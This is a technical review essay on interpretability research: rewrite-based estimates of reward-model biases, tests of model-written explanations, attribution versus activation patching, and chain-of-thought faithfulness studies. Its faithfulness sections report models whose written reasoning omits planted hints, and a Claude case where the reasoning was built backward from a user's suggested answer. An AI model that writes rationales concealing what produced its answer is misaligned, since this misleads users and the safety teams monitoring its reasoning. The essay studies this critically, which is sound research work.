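They therefore tested the method where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one experiment, they added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward score. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, fixing the typos along the way, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The one-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, which gives an effect of −2.0 for the vowel, while the two-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, which gives zero. As the researchers misspelled more of the words, the naive and one-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

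In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive reviews. Length should hardly affect its output. They resampled about 9,000 reviews to raise the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly, the one-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the two-rewrite estimate stayed flat. They also tested helpfulness, which should affect the score, on 5,148 responses scored by ArmoRM, a reward model that combines scores for 19 objectives. As they made helpful responses more likely to be complex, the naive estimate grew, but both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant.

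On ordinary data, the correction can remove most of the apparent effect. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from a question forum with their ArmoRM scores. One is a casual, uncapitalized reply about shooter games that scored 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, which suggests that length adds 0.038. But shortening that rewrite lowered the score by only 0.007, to 0.147, so most of the gain came from something else the rewriter did, perhaps tidying the prose. Averaged over all eight answers, the estimated effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two.

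Eight answers are too few to estimate how ArmoRM treats length. The instructions also don't specify how much "longer" or "shorter" an answer should be. If GPT-4o adds 100 words when lengthening an answer and then removes 50 when shortening it, the two rewrites differ by 50 words, while the original and the first rewrite differ by 100. Part of the drop in the estimate would then reflect the smaller difference in length.

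Across the full datasets, the naive method gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The company NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a bias toward length. Judging by the double rewrite, the newer model appears to have reduced the length bias less than the naive comparison implies, and it may have started to penalize complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.

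Later evidence indicates that the effect of length depends on the model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the verbose ones 477. If length made no difference, a model would score the concise and verbose answers above the wrong one equally often. An older model scored the verbose answer above the wrong one far more often than it scored the concise answer above the wrong one. Several newer models did the reverse, and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers and may have overcorrected.

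Each verbose answer was a single rewrite, so the rewriter may have changed more than verbosity. Fein and colleagues also removed a "length direction" from the model's activations and found that the gap shrank. They computed this direction as the difference between the average activations for verbose and concise answers, taken just before the model computes the score. The score is a weighted sum of that activation, so removing the direction must eliminate the average gap on the examples used to compute it, whatever the rewriter changed. The correction also worked on new data without lowering accuracy, which makes it a practical repair, though the direction may capture more than length.

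### Explanations that describe the winner

Rewriting tests require a researcher to choose the attribute in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose explanations for individual comparisons. The explainer is given a prompt, two responses, and which one the reward model scored higher, and it writes up to three short "mechanisms", such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." The researchers evaluated the mechanisms on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models.

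One of their metrics is preference-prediction accuracy. A second language model, acting as judge, receives one mechanism and both responses in random order, and picks the response that fits the mechanism better or declares a tie. The prediction is correct if the judge picks the response with the higher score. This is a weak form of predictive fidelity, because the winner was already known when the explainer wrote the mechanism. Any true description of how the winner differs from the loser will pass, even if the reward model ignores that difference.

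The other metrics use rewrites. In the add test, a language model adds the mechanism to the losing response, which should raise the score. In the remove test, it removes the mechanism from the winning response, which should lower the score. A mechanism passes a test if the score moves in the expected direction by any amount. The table gives the results for FsfairX.

| Source of the mechanisms | Prediction accuracy | Passes the add test | Passes the remove test | Passes both |
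|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from a fixed list of attributes | 74% | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, writing freely | 75% | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Trained explainer (Qwen3-4B) | 92% | 65% | 59% | 48% |

The first two rows have almost identical prediction accuracy, but mechanisms that GPT-4o wrote freely passed both rewriting tests much more often than attributes from the list. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation names something that changes the score. The gap between prediction accuracy and the pass rate was similar for the other two reward models, where GPT-4o's free explanations had a prediction accuracy of 79% and 77% and passed both tests 35% and 38% of the time.

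### How many failures belong to the rewriter

Some of the mechanisms that failed may still be real causes. The instructions forbid the rewriter to add facts, reasoning or examples, so it can't add a mechanism such as "supports the answer with examples" without breaking them. When it finds no suitable local edit, it returns nothing. The procedure also discards a mechanism before any rewriting unless a language model finds it clearly present in the winner and weaker or absent in the loser. The pass rates that He and colleagues report are for "all valid mechanisms", which may or may not include those discarded before rewriting.

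Of GPT-4o's mechanisms that failed the add test, only 15% to 19% passed the remove test, depending on the reward model. An edit unrelated to what the reward model rewards should still lower the score, and so pass the remove test, about half the time by chance. The much lower rate suggests that many failures had another cause. Many mechanisms may have counted as failures in both tests because nothing had been rewritten. GPT-4o may also have often named an attribute that the reward model penalizes, so that adding it lowered the score and removing it raised the score.

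In other failures, a mechanism passed one test but not the other. This might be due to one bad rewrite, or the mechanism might be necessary without being sufficient. If we attribute all of these failures to bad rewrites and count a mechanism as causal when it passed either test, the rates for GPT-4o rise to between 54% and 59%, still well below its prediction accuracy of 75% to 79%. Bad rewrites in a single direction therefore can't explain the whole gap.

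The rewriter can also help a mechanism pass when it shouldn't. He et al. rewrite each response once, without the correction that Reber et al. introduced. In one of their examples, the user asks "Why are waves always on land?" and the proposed mechanism is that the winner invites the user to say which type of wave they mean. The rewriter added this invitation to the loser in place of an irrelevant closing question about water waves on the moon. The score rose by 2.5, but removing the irrelevant question may have caused some or all of that rise.

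Removing the invitation from the winner lowered its score by 0.3, so the mechanism passed both tests. The winner had led by 8.8 points, however, and if we trust the remove test, the invitation accounts for about 4% of that lead. A pass means only that an attribute has some effect in the right direction. To find the main reason for a preference, an engineer would need to compare the size of the effect with the lead.

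He and colleagues had two language models rate the rewrites out of 10 for making the intended change and little else, and the average ratings were between 9.2 and 9.6. This check covered 50 pairs from one reward model, and one of the judges was the same model that had written the rewrites. The check also can't rule out the problem in the typo experiment, where a correction that most readers would consider harmless shifted the score by 2 points.

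To train the explainer, the researchers first taught it to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then had it propose several sets of mechanisms for each pair and trained it to favor the sets that passed both tests. On FsfairX, imitation alone gave 74% prediction accuracy and a 32% pass rate on both tests, so the improvement came from the reward model's feedback.

Training raised the share of mechanisms that passed both tests by about a third, and much of that improvement came from describing the winner correctly more often. A mechanism that passes both tests should nearly always fit the winner, because the procedure checks for this before rewriting. If so, dividing the pass rate by the prediction accuracy estimates how often a mechanism that fits the winner also moves the score. This gives 48% for GPT-4o and 53% for the trained explainer, so even after training, about half of the explanations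 that correctly describe the winner fail.

### Splitting the score among the model's parts

Explanations can also refer to the network's components. Most reward models are language models whose final step produces a score instead of a choice of token. Like the output of a linear probe, the score is a weighted sum of an activation, w·h + b, where h is now the last one. That activation is the sum of everything the layers added to the residual stream, so with e for the starting list of numbers,

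h = e + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₙ + MLPₙ)

A weighted sum of a total equals the total of the weighted sums. Substituting this sum for h therefore divides the score among the components:

score = w·e + (w·attention₁ + w·MLP₁) + … + (w·attentionₙ + w·MLPₙ) + b

Subtracting one response's split from another's divides the difference in their scores, and b cancels out. This attribution requires no sampling and no judgment about what an edit changed, unlike an estimate from rewrites.

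The formula is exact only if the score is a weighted sum of h itself, but these models rescale the last activation before computing the score, and *reward-lens* leaves the rescaling out of its attributions. ArmoRM departs further from the formula because it weights its 19 objectives differently for each prompt. For this model, *reward-lens* uses the plain average of the 19 directions instead.

An engineer can't predict the effect of changing a component even from an exact split, because the outputs of later components depend on earlier ones. Suppose the first layer contributes 1 to the score, and the second layer takes the first layer's output as input and contributes four times as much.

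| Component | Contribution to the score | Drop in the score if set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 | 5 |
| Second layer | 4 | 4 |

The contributions add up to the score of 5, and most of it comes from the second layer. But the second layer has nothing to multiply without the first, so removing the first layer lowers the score more than removing the second. Both columns are correct, even though they rank the layers in opposite orders.

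*reward-lens* compared the two rankings in ArmoRM and in Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For each model, it took one pair of responses from each of three categories and calculated how much each of the 64 attention and MLP updates contributed to the difference in scores. It then patched each update from the worse response into the run on the better one and measured how much the score changed. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of the contribution and the size of the patching effect.

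| Category of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Average | −0.26 | −0.03 |

These numbers would be close to 1 if attribution identified the components that have the largest effects when patched. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, at 5.6 points, but patching the first MLP had the largest effect, at 30.3 points. In the correctness pair, attention updates in the middle layers had the largest patching effects.

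The attribution results cover 200 pairs for each model and category, and the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of each 200. The patching results cover only one pair per category, because patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair. The correlations therefore come from six runs and do not show how much the result would vary from pair to pair.

### Whether patching gives the right answer

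The patching results have problems too, so they cannot be treated as the truth where attribution disagrees with them. If a researcher replaced everything at the start of the network, including the words themselves, the model would be processing the other response, and the score would change by exactly the difference between the two responses' scores. That change would be large, but it would not show how the model forms its preference.

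Patching the first MLP comes close to such a swap because the MLP's output at each position depends heavily on the word there, and the library copies that output at every position the two texts share. But the patch leaves the words' own starting activations unchanged, so each position combines information about a word from one response with information about an unrelated word from the other. The size of the effect suggests that this mixture disrupted the model. Skywork's scores for the two responses in a helpfulness pair differ by 6.4 points on average, so a clean swap should change the score by about that much, but the patch changed it by 30.3.

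The last MLP raises the opposite problem, because patching late MLPs had almost no effect. *reward-lens* attributes this to parallel routes that compensate for the change, which are known to hide a component's role. That can't explain the result for the last MLP, since no later layer exists to compensate. A more likely cause is how the library aligns responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text, but the model computes its score from the last position only. If the better response was longer, the patch never reached that position, and changing the last MLP anywhere else can't affect the score. If the better response was shorter, its last position received an activation from the middle of the other response, not the one the attribution compares it with.

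The toy example shows that attribution and patching can disagree even without such an error, so contributions still shouldn't be read as causes. But a high patching rank is no better evidence than a high attribution rank that the preference arises in a component. A fairer test would use two responses of equal length that differ in one attribute, so that positions match and a patch transfers only that difference. It would also compare rankings among components at similar depths, because attribution tends to rank late layers higher, while patching tends to rank early layers higher.

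*reward-lens* reports a steering test as further causal evidence. It computed directions for six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging, and measured how closely each aligned with Skywork's weights w. It then steered along each direction. The score changed linearly with steering strength, and the slope was steeper for directions with higher alignment. But the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment for every concept. Arithmetic alone would produce a nearly constant ratio if the layers before the weighted sum barely changed the direction, in which case steering would only measure the alignment again.

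The directions' labels are also doubtful. Adding the confidence direction raised Skywork's score by 0.77 per unit, and adding the hedging direction raised it by 0.71, although confident and hedged answers are near opposites. In the library's comparison of two pairs of actual responses, each pair with the same content, Skywork scored the confident version lower. Two pairs are weak evidence, but the conflict is a reason to test a concept by rewriting responses before concluding that a reward model rewards it.

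## The reasons a model writes down and the reasons that produced its answer

Unlike a reward model, which outputs only a number, a language model can write its own explanation. Because the explanation reads like a person's account of a decision, readers easily take it as a report of how the model reached its answer.

That reading combines three claims. Suppose a model advises against a drug for an elderly patient and writes that the patient's age makes the drug risky. The first claim is that this rationale helps an observer predict the model's advice for other patients. The second is that the advice depends on the written reasoning, so different reasoning would have led to different advice. The third is that the rationale correctly identifies what caused the answer, so here the model would have given different advice for a younger patient.

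When the model writes its rationale before answering, the question can affect the answer along two paths:

question → text → answer

question → answer

The answer depends on the text only if the upper path has an effect. Identifying the cause means considering both paths, because the patient's age could change the answer through the text or directly. A rationale can help an observer predict the model's behavior whichever path the model uses. The table shows three hypothetical models in which some of these claims hold and others don't.

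| What the model does | The rationale helps prediction | The answer depends on the text | The text names the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers first and then cites age, and its advice does change with age | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advises against the drug for everyone over 65, but afterwards cites kidney function, which declines with age | Yes | No | No |
| Writes reasoning that supports the user's opinion without mentioning it, then follows that reasoning | Only for users with the same opinion | Yes | No |

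### How much an explanation helps an observer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer guess its answer in a similar case. For example, the observer might know that the model diagnosed heart disease in one patient, and have to guess its answer for a second patient whose record differs in one or two entries. The observers were five language models. Each guessed once without the explanation and once with it, and the researchers checked both guesses against the model's actual answer.

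If a model is easy to predict anyway, an explanation has little room to help. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation has removed 30% of their errors. A gain of 1 means the observers always guess correctly with the explanation, and a negative gain means they guess less accurately with it than without it.

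The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them built from real records about patients, employees and bank customers. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers, with gains between 11% and 37%. Averaged over the models, the gain was 43% for diagnosing diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Some models give different answers to the same question, which limits how well anyone can predict them. For Qwen3-32B, this randomness explains only part of the shortfall, because an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a gain of 78%, while its explanations achieved 36%.

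Mayne and colleagues report that, for ten models, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five observers to guess wrong, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. An observer who believed the explanation would have expected it to continue again. Both answers spare the women, which suggests that gender influenced the choice, although one pair of answers can't establish a general preference.

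Mayne and colleagues judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether it helps an observer predict the model's behavior, but their main result supports only the claim that explanations help with prediction. We can see this from a comparison in which they replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The table gives the average gain for the three strongest models in each family.

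| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from borrowed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better than those borrowed from other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the computation they were explaining. Most of the benefit must therefore come from information another capable model can supply, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease.

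Explanations can also help an observer predict a model's behavior when they had no part in producing its answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared reasoning written before an answer with explanations written afterwards, which cannot have caused it, using yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. The earlier reasoning raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by 30.2 percentage points, and the later explanations raised it by 31.5. For a stronger judge, the increases were 14.9 and 15.6 points. The judges could decline to guess, so part of these increases may come from guessing more often, but the later explanations were still just as useful as the earlier reasoning.

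### Editing the steps between question and answer

Testing whether an answer depends on the text requires changing the text. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from an intermediate structure, such as a checklist. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric true or false and adding up the points. Suppose its marks add up to 6 and it writes a grade of 6. The researcher changes a two-point item from true to false and asks for the grade again. A model that uses the rubric should now write 4, while one that judged the student's answer directly may still write 6.

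The researchers tested 12 open models on four such tasks. The table shows the average share of cases, across models, in which the answer agreed with the structure before the edit, after the edit, and both times.

| Task | Structure edited | Before | After | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric marks | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking facts | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
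| Checking statements against a table | Database query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasize the gap between the "before" and "both" columns, which is about 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks. That gap overstates the problem, because "both" can never exceed "before". A model that followed edited structures exactly as often as its own would still show a gap unless it followed both in the same cases. Comparing "before" with "after" avoids this, but it shows an apparent improvement for tables because that task has only two verdicts. A verdict that contradicted the original query can agree with the edited one without changing.

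The programs provide the clearest evidence of a direct path. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, agreed with its own trace 74% of the time but with the edited trace only 17%. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, agreed with each 26% of the time. The program and its input remain in the prompt, so a model that reads code well can work out the output without the trace. In grading, where the rubric sets the points for each item, the largest Llama model agreed slightly more often with the edited trace than with its own (77% against 70%).

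A model may also use the edited structure but add up the points incorrectly. To remove this difficulty, Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass the structure to an external tool that calculated the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task, and they conclude that much of the original gap came from trouble applying the rule. But the tool also removes the direct path, because the model only has to copy the structure into the tool call and no longer produces the final answer itself. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a model without the tool miscalculated or ignored the structure. For programs, the researchers favor the explanation that the model ignored it. The tool is a good solution in either case for an engineer who needs a doctor's corrections to a checklist to take effect.

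Alternatively, the models may not have known which source to trust, because the edited structure contradicted the rest of the prompt. Somov and colleagues told them that someone might have altered the structure and that it should take priority. In grading, Qwen3-8B then agreed with the structure both times in 63% of cases, up from 52%, but in fact-checking the strongest wording lowered the share from 31% to 21%. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the grading figure to 73% but left fact-checking at 29%, close to the original 31%. Confusion about priority therefore doesn't explain most of the failures.

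### Corrupted reasoning and the choice of correct answers

Ordinary reasoning has no fixed rule that connects it to the answer, so researchers usually insert an error and check whether the model becomes less confident. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed one step, deleted all the steps after it, and measured the right answer's lead over the best wrong one:

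drop = 100 × (lead with intact reasoning − lead with corrupted reasoning) / size of the lead with intact reasoning

If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the drop is 75%. On school mathematics problems, two models had average drops above 96%. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of logic puzzles correctly, but its average drop was −52.5%, so its lead grew on average when the reasoning was corrupted. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model had already worked out the answer and that the reasoning distracted it. The reasoning did affect Gemma's confidence, but in the opposite direction from what its content implies.

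The large drops in mathematics are harder to interpret because the edit both introduces an error and removes the rest of the solution. A model's confidence might fall just because the calculation is unfinished. Comparing the corrupted text with correct reasoning cut off at the same point would separate the two effects.

Ye and colleagues also kept only problems that the models had answered correctly. This is a natural choice, since a model that got the problem wrong has no correct answer to lose, but it can bias the result. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the size of the bias. Let A be 1 if the model's answer changes as it should after an edit, and 0 otherwise. Let C be 1 if its original answer was correct, and 0 otherwise. Then

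score on correct answers − score on all answers = covariance of A and C / share of answers that are correct

The covariance is positive if the model responds properly to edits more often on problems it can solve than on problems it can't. Pan and Pan measured this with arithmetic problems, for which a program could calculate the right answer before and after each edit. These are the results for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

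| Original answer | Problems | Proper response to the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 515 | 299 (58.1%) |
| Wrong | 485 | 208 (42.9%) |
| All | 1,000 | 507 (50.7%) |

The covariance is the share of problems with both a correct answer and a proper response, minus the product of the two separate shares: 0.299 − 0.515 × 0.507 = 0.038. Dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074, the difference between 58.1% and 50.7%. Differences in the number of steps accounted for 43% of this gap, because problems with fewer steps are easier in both respects. Three other models also had positive gaps, between 1.6 and 6.0 points, but two of these gaps were too small to distinguish from chance.

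The formula applies to any test that scores only correct answers, but the 7.4 points may not carry over to tests like Ye's. Pan and Pan changed a value in the problem and presented the result as a new task, rather than editing the model's own reasoning. A proper response may therefore show only that the model can solve the new problem, which would naturally correlate with solving the original.

Selection may also explain a result in *Breaking the Chain*. Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which Somov and colleagues interpret as a difference in how models respond to the two kinds of edit. But the researchers introduced errors only into structures that a model had gotten right, and corrected only structures it had gotten wrong. The corrected cases were probably harder, so models might have followed fewer edits there even if they responded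 to both kinds in the same way.

### Concepts that appear with and without reasoning

Instead of editing the text, researchers can look inside the model for signs that its reasoning and its answer draw on the same concepts. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. They used an SAE to find features active at the answer position in both runs. Then they subtracted these shared features from the activation in the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

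Removing the shared features lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of features active in only one run, which had almost no effect. However, the degree of overlap between the runs hardly predicted the size of the drop. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median drop 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two measures were unrelated. High overlap is therefore weak evidence that the shared concepts produced the answer.

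The ablation shows that the direct answer depends on the shared features, but not that the later answer depends on the written reasoning. The model reads the same question in both runs, and the question could activate these features directly in each. Wang and colleagues also analyzed only cases in which the two answers agreed. This excludes cases where reasoning changed the answer, which are the ones where it most likely mattered.

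They also labeled the shared features in a few examples. Some features with large effects had labels that matched nothing in the written reasoning, which suggests that that reasoning left out part of what produced the answer. But the labels were generated automatically, and such labels often fail when researchers test them.

### Hints that the text doesn't mention

To test whether a rationale names the cause of an answer, researchers need to know the cause in advance. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a known cause by adding hints to multiple-choice prompts. For example, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always "(A)". Models often switched to the hinted answer and wrote rationales that justified it on other grounds. Researchers have since repeated the test with models trained to reason at length. Mayne and colleagues point out that the test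 becomes less informative as models improve, because newer models follow such hints less often.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the experiment with three kinds of hint: a statement that a Stanford professor favored one option, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. They counted only cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. In three small models, at least 80% of the rationales in these cases didn't mention the hint, for every type of hint and dataset. In two larger models, the figure was as low as 65% on one dataset.

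They accept these numbers but dispute the usual conclusion that the rationales are unfaithful. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens in a network, so a rationale may leave out the hint and still accurately describe other parts of the process. On this view, an omission makes the explanation incomplete, and showing that it is unfaithful requires further evidence.

One of their arguments is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. They sampled many rationales for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k mentioned it. With the professor hint, this chance reached about 90% for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16. But repetition makes even an uncommon event likely. If every rationale independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 rationales would be

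1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A reader who sees only one rationale would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for every hint, but the chance hardly rose for the metadata and black-square hints. Growth needn't be similar if the starting rates differ enough. A 0.1% chance per rationale would rise to only 1.6% over 16 attempts, which would look flat on a graph.

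Their evidence that hints act through the text is stronger. To separate the direct path from the path through the text, the researchers combined each version of the question with each version of the text. Let p(question, text) be the probability of the hinted answer, and let the "hinted text" be the reasoning that the model wrote after reading the hint. Then

direct effect = p(hinted question, original text) − p(original question, original text)

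effect through the text = p(original question, hinted text) − p(original question, original text)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and text. Adding the hint to the question alone raises it to 0.25, while replacing only the text with what the model writes when given the hint raises it to 0.40. The direct effect is 0.15 and the effect through the text is 0.30, so more of the hint's influence comes through the text, even though the text never mentions the hint.

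With the professor hint, the effect through the text was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two of the datasets and smaller for Gemma-3-4B on two. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which contains the answer in plain form, and the effect through the text was larger for the black squares.

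These results are good evidence against the view that rationales merely justify an answer the model has already chosen. They may be weaker evidence that the model uses the reasoning steps, because a rationale sometimes states its conclusion. If the hinted text ends by giving option B as the answer, the model could copy that letter without using the preceding steps. Removing the stated conclusion before swapping the texts would test this.

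The measurements also rely on a language model to judge whether a rationale mentions the hint, and it did so poorly. Only 36% of the rationales it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of those that did. Some rationales counted as omitting the hint therefore mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the analysis for two of their other tests using only rationales that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

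A written rationale can affect a model's answer without naming what caused the answer. If a professor's opinion leads the model to emphasize the evidence for option B, every sentence in the rationale may be true and the answer may depend on all of them. But the reader will expect the model to choose B even without the professor's opinion, and it won't. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out doesn't by itself make the written steps false. A safety team that monitors rationales for hidden influences has the same problem whether it calls such a rationale incomplete or unfaithful.

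Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a hint shaped a model's reasoning. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number, which the model can't calculate reliably, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5. When the researchers traced the active features, they found that the model had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for these numbers and for the division moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested a different answer, the model wrote reasoning that led to that one instead. The written reasoning presents the answer as following from the cosine and omits that the model had worked out the cosine from the suggested answer.

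### A model that describes carrying but adds another way

A simpler example from the same research has no planted hint and no apparent reason for the model to mislead anyone. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When asked how it got this, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

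The features active while the model produced the answer suggested a different method, with two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum by combining features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path used only the last digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths pick out 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The researchers found the same groups of features whether they gave the model the sum alone or asked the question in the conversation where the model described carrying.

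Carrying always gives the correct sum, so an observer who believes the model's description will correctly predict every addition that the model gets right. But the model wrote the description after the answer, so the answer can't have depended on it, and the researchers did not find the procedure it describes. Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation and its actual method come from different parts of training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to add "in its head" without such examples.

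The researchers also tested the last-digit path by intervening on it. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year of publication. When they replaced that feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the path controls the last digit, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 = 18 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 = 15 does. The evidence against carrying comes from the traced paths, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artifacts.

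Evidence from other models makes it less likely that language models generally add by carrying digits, as taught in school. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles while it climbs, and add two numbers by combining their positions on it. The researchers tested this account with interventions, but none of the three models was Claude, so the results don't establish how Claude adds.

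A different swap could show which of the two methods Claude uses. Suppose a researcher replaces the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 2 and 1 while the model adds 36 and 59. If the model carries, it should answer 83, because the last digits now add up to 3, with nothing to carry, and the tens digits add up to 8. If it combines an approximate sum with a last digit, it should answer 93, because the approximate sum is still near 92 and the last digit is now 3.

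## Interventions that succeed through a mechanism the model does not normally use

The swap proposed for Claude can distinguish carrying from combining two estimates only if the inserted feature acts through the computation Claude ordinarily uses for sums. Most conclusions from patching depend on the same kind of assumption. When a researcher changes one part of an activation and the output changes as an explanation predicted, the researcher concludes that the model uses that part. This follows only if the altered activation affected the output through the model's ordinary computation.

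Suppose the engineer trains a direction so that patching along it, from refused prompts into harmless ones, makes the model refuse. The patch also works on new prompts. But it may create an activation that no prompt produces, and later layers may turn that activation into a refusal through a dormant pathway, a route that an intervention can activate but ordinary inputs never do. The direction would then cause refusals at the values the engineer imposed without explaining why the model refuses the nurse. Repairing whatever sets that direction on ordinary prompts would miss the part responsible.

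### How two inactive units can imitate a working one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the network computes

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

The output therefore always equals x, and unit 3 alone produces it. Unit 1 carries the input, but its weight of 0 disconnects it from the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but its value is 0 for every input.

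A researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from a run on x = 5. A successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the researcher patches | Units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The disconnected unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The silent unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The working unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The mixed direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
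| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The mixed direction, (1, 1, 0), combines the disconnected unit with the silent one. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4). The dot product of this difference with the direction is 4, and dividing by the direction's squared length, 2, gives 2. The patch therefore adds 2 × (1, 1, 0) = (2, 2, 0), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch takes information about which input to imitate from the disconnected unit and writes some of it onto the silent unit, which can affect the output. The silent unit now has a value of 2, which no input can give it.

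Ablation doesn't expose the mistake. Removing the mixed direction from the run on x = 5 changes the units from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5). The output falls to 0, as it would if the researcher had removed the working unit. The mixed direction therefore appears necessary and sufficient, although neither of its units contributes to the output on an ordinary run.

One could object that the mixed direction does contribute to the output, but that the opposite mixture, (1, −1, 0), cancels its effect. Patching along this opposite mixture adds (2, −2, 0) and lowers the output by 4, as much as patching along the mixed direction raises it. We can therefore describe the network as computing x from the working unit alone or as computing x + x − x. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between these descriptions is artificial in so small a network, but think it is less arbitrary in a language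 model, where attention heads and MLPs have recognizably different functions.

### The disputed case in GPT-2

Their main language model example is GPT-2 small completing sentences like the earlier one in which John, whose name appears twice, gives a drink to Mary. Previous work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layer 9 and later use this signal to copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to play almost no part.

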